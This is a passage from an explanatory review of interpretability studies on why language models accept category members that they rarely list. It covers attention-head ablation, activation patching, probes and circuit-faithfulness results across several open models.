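Picking out the fruit is one of six tasks in the study. For each task, the researchers searched for a separate group of heads, then disabled that group to see whether the model could still do the task. They disabled a head by making the last token attend only to the marker at the start of the text, so that the head couldn't bring in anything from the list. Since every test prompt was one that Llama-70B normally answered correctly, accuracy started at 100%:

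| Task | Heads disabled | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy with random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select the matching item | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Select its letter (a, b, c...) | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Select the first match | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Select the last match | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matches | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Check whether there is a match | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

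Selecting depends heavily on filter heads. An accuracy of 22.5% is about what guessing would give on a list of four or five items, so the model seems to have lost nearly all its ability to tell which item was the fruit. (The 0.4% for letters is far below guessing, so disabling those heads must have disrupted something else as well, perhaps the link between items and letters.)

Disabling the 21 heads hardly affected the model's ability to check whether a list contained a member of a category. A typical prompt gave a list that included a refrigerator and a toaster, then asked "Do you see a kitchen appliance in the list above?" The model still answered Yes or No correctly 98.6% of the time.

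This result bears most directly on listing and judging, but it shows only that the model doesn't need those particular 21 heads at the end of the prompt in order to check. It doesn't show that the model uses filter heads to produce a member and something else to judge one. The 21 heads aren't the 79 that the model uses to select, and they had little influence on checking in the first place, since patching their queries from one checking prompt into another seldom produced the expected answer. The search had probably missed the heads that matter for checking, which would explain why accuracy stayed high when the 21 were disabled. A more informative experiment would disable the 79 selecting heads and then ask the model to check. If accuracy stayed near 99%, the two tasks would clearly differ in the heads they need, whereas a large drop would show that they share some.

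The timing may also differ between the two tasks. The researchers searched for heads, and disabled them, only at the end of the prompt. In the question about a kitchen appliance, the model could compare "appliance" with the list as soon as it reads that word, and settle on Yes before it reaches "Answer:". It might even use the same heads, which the experiment left intact at that earlier point. A yes/no answer is also simpler to pass along than the identity of one item out of five, so more parts of the network may be able to supply it when some heads are disabled.

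An experiment with another model suggests that selecting a list member and checking whether the list has one at least draw on the same part of the text. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B lists of characters with one trait each, such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." Some prompts had the model say whether the list included anyone tall, and others had it name the tall character. They then patched in activity from a list where Alice had a different trait. Patching Alice's sentence changed the answers to both kinds of question, but patching the next sentence, about Bob, had virtually no effect on either, even though a simple classifier could read Alice's trait from Bob's tokens.

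So both tasks seem to depend on the item's own representation, even if different heads read it. The comparison with categories isn't exact, because these prompts state that Alice is tall, whereas a model must already know that a peach is a fruit. The result about Bob also shows that classifiers can detect information the model never uses. The filter-head classifier is less prone to this problem because it relies on the model's own queries and keys.

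In both studies, the model has to decide whether a list contains a match, which is a slightly different task from deciding whether an olive is a fruit. Researchers have done less work on what happens inside models when they answer plain membership questions. *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (2025), for example, documents how unreliably models answer questions about set membership but leaves the internal causes to later research.

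### When the question comes before the list

In all the results so far on filter heads, the question follows the list. When the question came first, patching the queries had almost no effect on Llama-70B, and Gemma-27B's score fell from 0.824 to 0.055. Both models still answered about 99% of the prompts correctly, so they must have found the right item by another method.

The order of the list and the question matters because, in this kind of language model, each token's representation can draw only on that token and the ones before it. If the list comes first, the representation of "peach" can't reflect the question. If the question comes first, the model can compare each item with the category as it reads the item, and store the result in the item's representation. At the end, it only has to find the item marked as a match. Programmers call this eager evaluation, as opposed to lazy evaluation,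 which waits until the result is needed.

*Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) shows how much this one-way flow can matter. Ok and Lee gave 21 open models multiple-choice questions about a passage. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came first, but 54.5% when it came after the question and options and the models had to read the options without having seen it. When they put the passage first but blocked the models from using it while reading the options, accuracy fell to 42.5%. Putting the question late doesn't hurt fruit selection in the same way, presumably because a peach is a fruit whatever else the prompt contains. The model can store that fact while reading the list and use it later.

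Sen Sharma and colleagues tested for the marks in two ways. First, they removed the marks by again replacing every item with a version from neutral text. With this replacement, accuracy was 96% when the question came last but fell to 46% when it came first. The items still carried the information that a peach is a fruit, so they had presumably lost the record of whether they matched the question.

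The second test put a mark on the wrong item. In the slides' example, a prompt asks for the fruit and then lists watch, peach, truck, monkey and knife. The researchers replaced the representation of "monkey" with one from a prompt that asked for an animal, where monkey was the right answer. They replaced the other four with representations from prompts that asked for something else, such as furniture, so that none carried a mark. The model chose the monkey, although the prompt still asked for a fruit. The same replacements had almost no effect when the question came after the list.

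The full experiment also copied activity at the end of the prompt from another run, one layer at a time. The model chose the marked item when the copying was in an early layer, but gave the other run's answer when it was in a late layer, as one would expect if the model has already made its choice by then.

The planted mark is good evidence that the model stores something about the question in each item's representation, but it may not be a simple yes-or-no label. The monkey's representation might record both that the question was about animals and that a monkey is one, and the model might compare the two later. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to isolate the mark from the rest of the item's representation, but the experiment replaced the whole representation.

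Marks also don't replace filter heads entirely. Without marks, accuracy is still 46%, about twice what guessing would give on a list of four or five items. In Gemma-27B, a query from a prompt with the question last still scored 0.412 when the researchers patched it into a prompt with the question first. Sen Sharma and colleagues conclude that the two methods run in parallel, and that the marks usually have more influence when the question comes first.

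Word order might affect a yes/no question about a single item for the same reason. In "Is an olive a kind of fruit?", the model reads "olive" before "fruit", so it can't mark the olive as a match and has to compare the two at "fruit" or later. "Does the category of fruit include olives?" would let it compare them at "olives". If the two wordings produced different answers, part of the validator's sensitivity to wording could come from word order. Sen Sharma and colleagues studied only lists, so this is a prediction.

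### Lists in the prompt and lists from memory

A prompt such as "An example of a fruit is a" doesn't contain the word "peach", so there is no key for it that a query could match. The model has to get from "fruit" to "peach" using what it learned in training. Filter heads alone therefore can't explain why a model so rarely lists quince. They are more relevant to a validator, because a yes/no question contains the item, but even there the evidence is indirect.

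The selecting prompts also have exactly one right answer, whereas a listing prompt has dozens. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) provides some evidence from a task with several right answers, in which a model that takes in images as well as text had to list the panels of a picture that contained a given shape. When four panels matched, 18 heads involved in finding them put 80% of the attention they gave the image on those four. The panel that the model named first got 27% of that share, barely more than the 25% an even split would give it. These heads seem to find the whole set of matches without strongly favoring any of them, and the order of the answers comes from the panels' positions. If a model recalled fruit from memory in a similar way, its preference for apples would have to arise at some other step. But shapes in a picture don't differ in typicality as apples and quinces do, so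 the analogy may not hold.

Studying only correct answers is another serious limitation for this subject, because the generator–validator gap consists partly of errors. The restriction hardly matters for selecting, where Llama-70B was right 99% of the time, but it excludes about 9% of the checking prompts and a third of the counting prompts. The excluded checking prompts include those where the model denied that a list contained a category member when it did, which are the closest thing in the study to Gemma-2-2B's No about olives. The sample prompts also use clear members, such as peaches and buses, so they don't show how filter heads handle less clear ones, such as a lamp as furniture or a tomato as a fruit.

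Most of the detailed results, including the table of disabled heads, come from Llama-70B alone. The basic patching result also appeared in three other models, with scores on object categories of 0.824 for Gemma-27B, 0.856 for Gemma-9B and 0.826 for Llama-8B. In the two smaller models, the heads for one task transferred slightly less well to other tasks. Sen Sharma and colleagues suspect that each head in a small model serves more purposes, which would make its role harder to isolate. That could make the method harder to use on a model as small as Gemma-2-2B.

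## One category representation or separate routes

Filter heads help explain how a model matches an item to a category when the prompt contains both, but they don't show whether the model uses the same knowledge when it lists fruit from memory. The simplest possibilities are that it uses one shared representation or two separate routes, but a shared representation can also work on one kind of prompt and fail on another. Most published results fit one of four explanations. In the table, a "store" is wherever the model holds the information that quinces are fruit, and a "circuit" is the set of components that account for most of the model's performance on a task.

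| Explanation | Why lists and judgments differ | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate stores | The model learned what counts as fruit twice, once for producing words and once for judging them | Changing what the model accepts leaves its lists alone, and the reverse |
| One store, different circuits | Both tasks use the same information, but different components retrieve it | Changing the store affects both tasks, while disabling one circuit affects only one |
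| One circuit, different activation | One of the prompts activates the shared components too weakly | Boosting those components on the failing prompt corrects the answer |
| One memory strength | Recognizing an item takes a weaker memory than recalling it | The model accepts items it can't produce but doesn't produce items it rejects, and more training data closes the gap |

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same model. It could have a single store of category knowledge, use partly different circuits to list members and to judge membership, and represent quinces less strongly than apples.

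### Why behaviour alone can't decide

Suppose a model accepts quinces as fruit but almost never lists them, even after a frequency correction. It may have separate stores for listing and judging, with quince missing from the one used for listing. Or it may have one store and two circuits, in which case the yes/no question supplies the word "quince", while the listing prompt requires the model to retrieve it from "fruit". The listing prompt might also activate the right components too weakly, or quinces might have appeared too rarely in the training data for the model to recall them. More lists and yes/no answers of the same kind would not distinguish these explanations.

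A large gap between judging and generating can arise even when both depend on the same model probabilities. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, to tell correct Hamiltonian cycles from incorrect ones. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The score for each proposed cycle was based on how much training had changed the model's probability of writing it. The trained model accurately distinguished correct cycles from incorrect ones but never wrote a correct one.

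For example, suppose training raises a correct route's probability from one in a billion to five in a billion, and halves an incorrect route's from one in a thousand to one in two thousand. The scores favor the correct route because they compare each probability with its baseline, but the model is still 100,000 times as likely to write the incorrect one. Generation and verification both use the same probabilities here, so separate stores or circuits can't be the cause of the disagreement. The frequency-corrected listing score is similar because it also compares an answer's probability with a baseline.

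If recognition only takes a weaker memory than recall, a model shouldn't produce an answer and then reject it, as Gemma-2-2B did with olives. Memory strength alone doesn't explain that result, though a bias towards answering No may also have contributed. Training Gemma only on yes/no questions also changed what it generated. This is weak evidence against separate stores, because both kinds of prompt use the same weights and training could have altered two stores at once.

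### Separate circuits for adding and checking

The clearest evidence of separate circuits comes from arithmetic. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small models (1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters) short word problems that required adding two single-digit numbers. Each problem came with a solution, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", and the model had to say whether the solution was valid.

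When only one of the two numbers was wrong, the models often noticed. Qwen-2.5-1.5B correctly classified about 60% of pairs of one faulty and one correct solution, and a version of it trained for mathematics classified about 99%. When the same wrong number appeared in both places ("5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples"), all four models had great difficulty. Qwen-2.5-1.5B got only 12.4% of these pairs right, because it usually called the faulty solution valid. Yet all four models always gave the correct sum when they completed the equation themselves.

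Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the checking to "consistency heads", attention heads in the lower and middle layers that respond when the digits of the equation's result match those of the final answer. These heads don't add 5 and 8 again, so they don't detect an error that appears in both places. The researchers took the activity of six such heads from a prompt where the numbers disagreed and patched it into one where the error was repeated, which changed the verdict in many cases.

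The circuit for addition lies mostly in higher layers. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the correct sum from the model's internal activity. The probe succeeded only in the higher layers, after the model had done its checking. To test whether this timing was the problem, they took activity from layer 22, where the sum was available, and added it to layer 1. Qwen's accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points, and its accuracy on errors in the equation alone did not fall much.

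That last experiment favors one store used by different circuits over separate stores. The checking circuit could use the sum as soon as it had access to it. If the model had learned arithmetic twice, once well and once badly, passing the sum to that circuit shouldn't have helped so much.

All of this concerns sums, and there is good reason to doubt that it carries over to categories. A model computes 5 + 8 over many layers, but the experiments on filter heads suggest that it adds the fact that a peach is a fruit to the item's representation as it reads the word. For familiar items, the information should therefore be available before any checking starts. A delay is more plausible for rare items, if a model needs more layers to identify them. Consistency heads also depend on finding the same number twice in the prompt, and "Is an olive a kind of fruit?" has no comparable repetition. Category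 judgments could still follow the same general pattern, in which a validator relies on a quick comparison and doesn't use information that the generator can compute.

### Information that doesn't reach the answer

A model may also represent something correctly but not use that representation when it answers. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared probes with the models' own answers in six open base models and their versions further trained as assistants. One test covered the truth of statements with and without negation, such as "Madrid is not in France". In every model, probes could detect perfectly or almost perfectly whether these statements were true, but several base models gave answers that didn't reflect this. Further training corrected the answers.

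Laubrock then swapped internal activity between the base and trained versions to locate the correction. From the middle layers onward, the correction was in the part of the prompt after the statement, where the model processes the question and prepares its answer. In earlier layers, the representation of the statement also contributed, strongly in one of the four models tested this way. The improvement therefore came mainly, but not entirely, from how the models read the information.

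In signal detection theory, sensitivity is how well answers separate true statements from false ones, and the criterion is the cutoff for saying Yes. A bias towards No moves only the criterion, so it can't explain why a model would rank false statements above true ones. A model that does this must be misusing the information it has.

Laubrock's pilot work shows both problems. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote German chat messages, and four commercial models then judged whether these and other messages came from a person or an AI. GPT-5.4 recognized at most 7% of its own messages as AI-written, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%. But Claude's confidence ratings ranked the messages fairly well, with an AUROC between 69% and 90% depending on the prompt, so its problem was largely its criterion for calling a message AI-written. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings had an AUROC of only 20% to 34%, so it tended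 to rank the messages backwards.

For categories, this would mean that Gemma represents olives as fruit and uses that information to complete a sentence but not to answer a question. A probe trained on clear cases and tested on olives could check this, though even a successful probe would show only that the information is present. Misreading is less likely to explain the whole gap, because the validators in the tests on Rosch's categories already rank items well, with AUROCs of about 95%.

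A model can use mostly the same components to answer two forms of a question and still give different answers. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Gemma-3-12B comparing two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. The model rated their similarity 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The researchers traced the circuits for ratings and for categorical answers in five open models. They found that the circuits share a part in the middle and later layers, which they call the Latent Evaluator, and then split. Of 17 attention heads they analyzed in Gemma-3-12B on a grammar task, 3 were shared, 9 served only ratings and 5 served only categorical answers.

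This supports one store and different circuits, but both tasks are forms of judging, so it isn't evidence about listing. It may not apply to membership questions either. When Feldhus and colleagues disabled the Latent Evaluator in Qwen2.5-7B, the model could no longer judge texts properly, yet its accuracy on a set of true/false factual claims rose from 81.5% to 84.0%. Disabling the same number of random components reduced it to 48.0%. "An olive is a fruit" is more like a factual claim than a similarity rating, so the circuit for judging texts is probably not the one that judges membership, at least in that model. But in Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on the same claims fell to about 48% whether they disabled the Latent Evaluator or random components.

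### The same heads at different strengths

Failures could also come from components that respond to both prompts, but more weakly to one. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied two ways of prompting a model to do the same task. An instruction describes the task ("The capital city of Japan is"), while an example-based prompt demonstrates it ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). On antonyms, Llama-3.1-8B was up to four times as accurate with one prompt as with another.

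Yang and colleagues translated the output of each attention head into the words it made most likely. Some heads, which they call lexical task heads, produced words for the task instead of the answer. For both prompts about Japan, for example, one of these heads produced "cities". Others, which they call retrieval heads, produced the answer, such as "Tokyo". Across 17 tasks, an average of 73% of the lexical task heads were the same whether the prompt used instructions or examples.

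They also tested whether the shared heads do the same job for instructions and for examples. They averaged the heads' activity over many prompts, so that it represented the task but no particular answer, and patched it into the prompt "Japan:" alone. Activity from instructions and from examples raised accuracy by similar amounts, but activity from the related task of naming a country's currency did not have the same effect.

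Prompts that led to wrong answers activated fewer of these heads, and less strongly. Boosting the heads corrected some of the failures and made the retrieval heads favor the right answer more. Other failures seemed to come from a competing task. After the examples "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea", the model answered "Bluesmobile" with "America" instead of the manufacturer, Dodge. North Korea is both the missile's maker and its country of origin, and this ambiguous example activated heads for naming a country.

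Earlier studies had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. As Yang and colleagues recount, Todd and others had identified heads that represent a task when a prompt gives examples, and Davidson and others found in 2025 that instructions rely on a mostly different set. The two findings are compatible because the earlier work selected heads by their effect on performance, while Yang and colleagues selected "lexical" heads, whose output describes the task in words. They also used a lenient standard, counting a head if one of its ten most likely words matched a list of terms for the task in at least 10% of prompts. The amount of sharing researchers find therefore depends partly on which heads they count, and the lexical heads explain from 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task.

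Neither set of studies compared listing with yes/no judging. With both instructions and examples, the model has to produce the answer itself, so 73% estimates the overlap between two kinds of generator prompt. Overlap with a validator prompt could well be lower, since the answer is Yes or No instead of a word like "Tokyo". The idea of competing tasks may be easier to apply here. If Llama-3.2-3B sometimes continues "poodles are a kind of" with a word like "small", it may be describing poodles instead of classifying them, and boosting heads that represent the task of naming a category might correct that.

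### Enough to recognize but not to recall

According to the memory-strength explanation, a model can recognize a fact once it has learned it to a certain strength, but must learn it better to produce it. The best evidence comes from the experiments with invented facts in *The Future of Facts*, which describes three stages. With too little exposure, a model can neither verify nor generate a fact. With somewhat more, it can verify the fact but not generate it, and with enough it can do both. This gap exists only in the middle stage, although Phi-4 Mini, one of the smaller models, never got past that stage. Training loss, the usual measure of progress, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

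The researchers looked for the same stages in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 using facts that get different amounts of coverage: closing prices of the S&P 500 stock index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. Older and less widely covered facts tended to fall in the earlier stages, and lottery numbers did not fully reach the last stage for any year. Asking the models to reason more did not close the gap.

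These results are consistent with a single memory strength but don't establish it, because two separate routes that learn at different speeds would produce the same three stages. The paper mentions psychological theories in which human recall and recognition use related but partly distinct mechanisms. Where the middle stage begins also depends partly on how hard the test's wrong answers are to reject. A model that remembers only that a basketball team scored about 100 points can reject a score of 60 without being able to give the right one.

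Models that had learned to produce a new answer still accepted the old one. This result fits separate stores, but a single store could also produce it if the new answer had become stronger while the old one remained strong enough to recognize. The model would then generate only the stronger answer but could say Yes to both.

The explanation applies more directly to naming prompts such as "Quinces are a kind of" than to listing, where "quince" has to compete with other fruits no matter how often it appears in the training data. For listing, researchers would need to examine the frequency-corrected score.

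Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found a similar pattern when they tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it when given the text that precedes it in its article. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. The strongest models encoded rare facts almost as often as popular ones, but the difference in recall often exceeded 25 percentage points.

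The definitions exaggerate this gap. A fact counted as encoded if the model passed either of two tests, but it counted as known only if the model answered all four questions correctly. If a model succeeded on each test and question 90% of the time, independently, 99% of the facts would count as encoded and only 66% as known, even though no test or question was harder than another. Real results on the same fact won't be independent, which makes the effect smaller, but it probably still explains some of the reported gap.

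A comparison within the study avoids this problem and is closer to category listing. A model might know that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but be unable to say which band played its first gig there. Models were worse at such reverse questions when they had to produce the answer, but not when they could choose it from several options. Text about unusual fruit probably has the same bias. An article about quinces is likely to say that the quince is a fruit, but few articles about fruit in general mention quinces. Naming the quince's category would then follow the direction in which the model learned the fact, and listing fruit would be the reverse question. This would explain why a model can accept quince as a fruit, and name its category, without listing it.

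*Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that after a model was fine-tuned on a specialized subject, the share of trivia questions it answered exactly right fell from 65.0% to 44.0%, but its scores on two multiple-choice tests stayed the same or rose slightly. Those tests covered different facts from the trivia questions, so the comparison can't show that the model still recognized the answers it no longer produced.

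Giving the model a hint is a more direct way to find memories too weak to recall unaided. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) supplies only the first token of the correct answer and lets the model finish it, using the first tokens of wrong answers as a control. If a fruit's name is several tokens long, the same method could show whether a model that never lists that fruit can still complete its name when asked for a fruit.

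### Three studies of categories

The evidence so far comes from sums, texts and facts. Three studies tested category knowledge itself, although none compared listing with judging.

*On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations* (Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues, 2020) tested BERT, an early Google language model that fills in missing words. It used 576 items in the singular ("A car is a ___") and in the plural ("cars are ___"), and checked which of nine category names BERT ranked most likely. BERT correctly completed the singular car sentence with "vehicle" but the plural one with "trees".

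| Result | Share of items |
|---|---|
| Right in both forms | 36.6% |
| Right only in the singular | 30.9% |
| Right only in the plural | 7.4% |
| Wrong in both forms | 25% |

BERT was right about 67.5% of items in the singular, 44.1% in the plural, and 36.6% in both forms. If the singular and plural results had been unrelated, it would have been right in both forms for about 30% of items, only a little less than the actual figure. The correlation between getting the singular right and getting the plural right is roughly 0.3.

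BERT may have relied on sentences it had seen. Its accuracy was 78.3% when an item and its category appeared on Wikipedia in the form "x is a y". The plural sentences were also a less natural way to name a category, because "cars are" is usually followed by an adjective such as "expensive". Ravichander and colleagues also tested a classifier on BERT's representations. It judged whether an item belonged to a category with 92.8% accuracy for categories it had seen in training, but only 58.5% for new ones, where guessing would give 50%. The classifier seems to have learned about particular categories rather than a general pattern for "is a kind of".

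Current models are much stronger than BERT and are unlikely to call cars trees. The result is still useful because both prompts are naming prompts. If two wordings of one task can produce different answers for 38% of items, a mismatch between naming and judging isn't by itself evidence of a special division between generators and validators. A model might have many loosely connected routes, one for each kind of sentence.

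More recent work suggests that some category knowledge is not tied to particular sentences. Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, connected language models to an image model never trained on text. They kept both models fixed and trained only a small network between them, which turned images into input for the language model. During training, the combined system answered questions such as "Is there a crow in this image?" In the strictest version, it never saw an image labeled "bird" or any other broad category.

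The system could still answer "Is there a bird in this image?" better than chance. The knowledge that crows are birds must have come from the language model, since a version with a randomly initialized language model performed close to chance. The main results are for Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and results for small Llama models were similar.

Xu and colleagues then swapped the labels. When the swaps stayed within categories, so that "crow" went with pictures of penguins and "cardinal" with eagles, the system did about as well as before. When "crow" went with kayaks and "cardinal" with hummus, it did far worse. A system that applied the rule "if it is a crow, it is a bird" would have done well in both cases. The category seems to work more like a region that similar things fall into than a rule, and the system could use it only if the pictures of its members also resembled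 each other.

This is the best evidence that a yes/no answer can draw on category knowledge that the model learned in another setting, as a single store would allow. But in the same study, categories that the language model judged more accurately in text were no easier for the system to recognize in pictures, while categories whose pictures looked alike were easier. This fits a single store less well, because if both tasks relied on one store and little else, better knowledge in text should have helped. The study also used only yes/no questions, so it did not test whether lists would draw on the same store.

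Ni, Xiao and colleagues (2024) made the closest comparison of generating with judging in *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs*. They wrote each task in two forms. In one, the model had to complete a passage such as "John has an apple. Mary has a dog ... So Mary has a kind of", where the answer is "animal". In the other, the model was given the passage with a complete statement and had to say whether the statement was true. They traced the circuits for eight tasks in Vicuna-33B, an open model from 2023.

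The two forms shared a group of attention heads that respond to whether a statement is true. Of the most important heads, two respond to true statements and two to false ones. In the yes/no form, later components turn their signal into Yes or No. In the completion form, the signal passes to other heads, which help the model find "dog" and retrieve "animal". Ni and colleagues therefore describe one shared circuit for truth with different parts after it, which is close to the second explanation in the table.

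However, the shared heads work on different text in the two forms. Every prompt began with a worked example, and in the completion form the heads respond to the answer in that example. Their signal helps the model repeat the procedure, but they don't check the answer the model is about to give. Sharing these heads therefore doesn't mean that the model uses its judgment of whether dogs are animals to produce "animal". A prompt with no worked example, such as "An example of a fruit is a", would not use this path.

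The four heads seem to carry a fairly general signal of whether a statement is true. A small classifier given only their activity sorted true and false statements from another data set with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 89.7% for the whole model. If Gemma has similar heads, they would be a sensible place to look for the reason it answered No about olives.

### Circuits found on correct answers

Ni and colleagues chose tasks that Vicuna-33B solved with high accuracy. Bertolazzi and colleagues traced their checking circuits on prompts that the models had classified correctly, Yang and colleagues identified shared heads from correct answers, and the work on filter heads also left out errors. Focusing on successful cases makes circuits easier to find, but those circuits may not explain the models' errors.

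Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. One of their tasks was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is "John". They took several published or automatically found circuits for this task in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, and neutralized everything outside each one. On prompts that the full model got right, the circuits made the same choice as the model 97.3% to 99.5% of the time. On prompts that it got wrong, they made the same choice only 11.4% to 41.7% of the time. There were only two names to choose from, so in the remaining cases the circuits gave the right answer.

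The circuits failed to reproduce some of the model's errors partly because they left out a few attention heads that can decide its wrong answers but hardly affect its correct ones. When Zhang and colleagues added heads at 63 positions to a well-known circuit of 26 heads, the share of errors it reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%. Its agreement with the model's correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point.

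The difference was smaller on some other tasks, and it comes partly from close calls, where the model only narrowly favors its answer. On a set of science questions, a circuit for Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 80.0% of the model's correct answers and 54.9% of its errors, but only 46.7% of the correct answers that were as close as the errors. Olives and other borderline items are also close calls, so a circuit found with clear cases such as peaches and hammers might be unreliable for them whether or not the model answers correctly.

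Even if listing and judging shared nearly every component on clear cases, a few unshared attention heads could produce most of the contradictions. To explain the generator–validator gap in terms of circuits, researchers would have to trace the circuits on items where the two answers conflict.

### Patching between listing and judging

No published study appears to have patched activity between a listing prompt and a yes/no question about the same category. Ni and colleagues found the circuits for completion and judgment separately and then compared them. Yang and colleagues did patch between prompts, but those prompts all called for an answer.

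A simple version of the experiment would test Gemma's contradiction about olives. Researchers could copy the representation of "olives" from the naming prompt into the yes/no question. If the answer changed to Yes, the question must have led the model to represent olives differently. If it stayed No, the more likely cause would be the later steps that use the representation, or a general bias towards answering No.

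Listing is harder to test because the prompt doesn't contain the item. Researchers could copy the representation of "vehicle" from a listing prompt into "Is a bus a fruit?", in place of "fruit", and see whether the model answers Yes. But the copied representation might carry only the word's identity, which the model could then look up in a separate store for judging.

A stronger test would change what the model has learned about one item. Suppose researchers altered a model until it accepted thimbles as fruit, using only yes/no questions and changing as few weights as possible. The four explanations make different predictions about its lists:

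- With separate stores, the frequency-corrected listing score for "thimble" should stay the same.
- With one store and different circuits, it should rise if the change affected the store, but not if it affected only the judging circuit.
- With one circuit at different levels of activation, it should rise, and boosting the shared heads should raise it further.
- With one memory strength, it should rise more slowly than the yes/no score, and "thimble" might never appear in an actual list.

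The second and fourth predictions overlap with the others, so a single result might not settle the question. It would help to train a model to list thimbles as fruit and then ask it whether a thimble is a fruit. If it still said no, it would be hard to defend the idea that a single memory strength underlies both listing and judging. Researchers would also need to train the model to accept thimbles as fruit using one wording of the yes/no question, then test it with another. If the change didn't carry over even between two wordings, its failure to carry over to lists would be little evidence about listing in particular.
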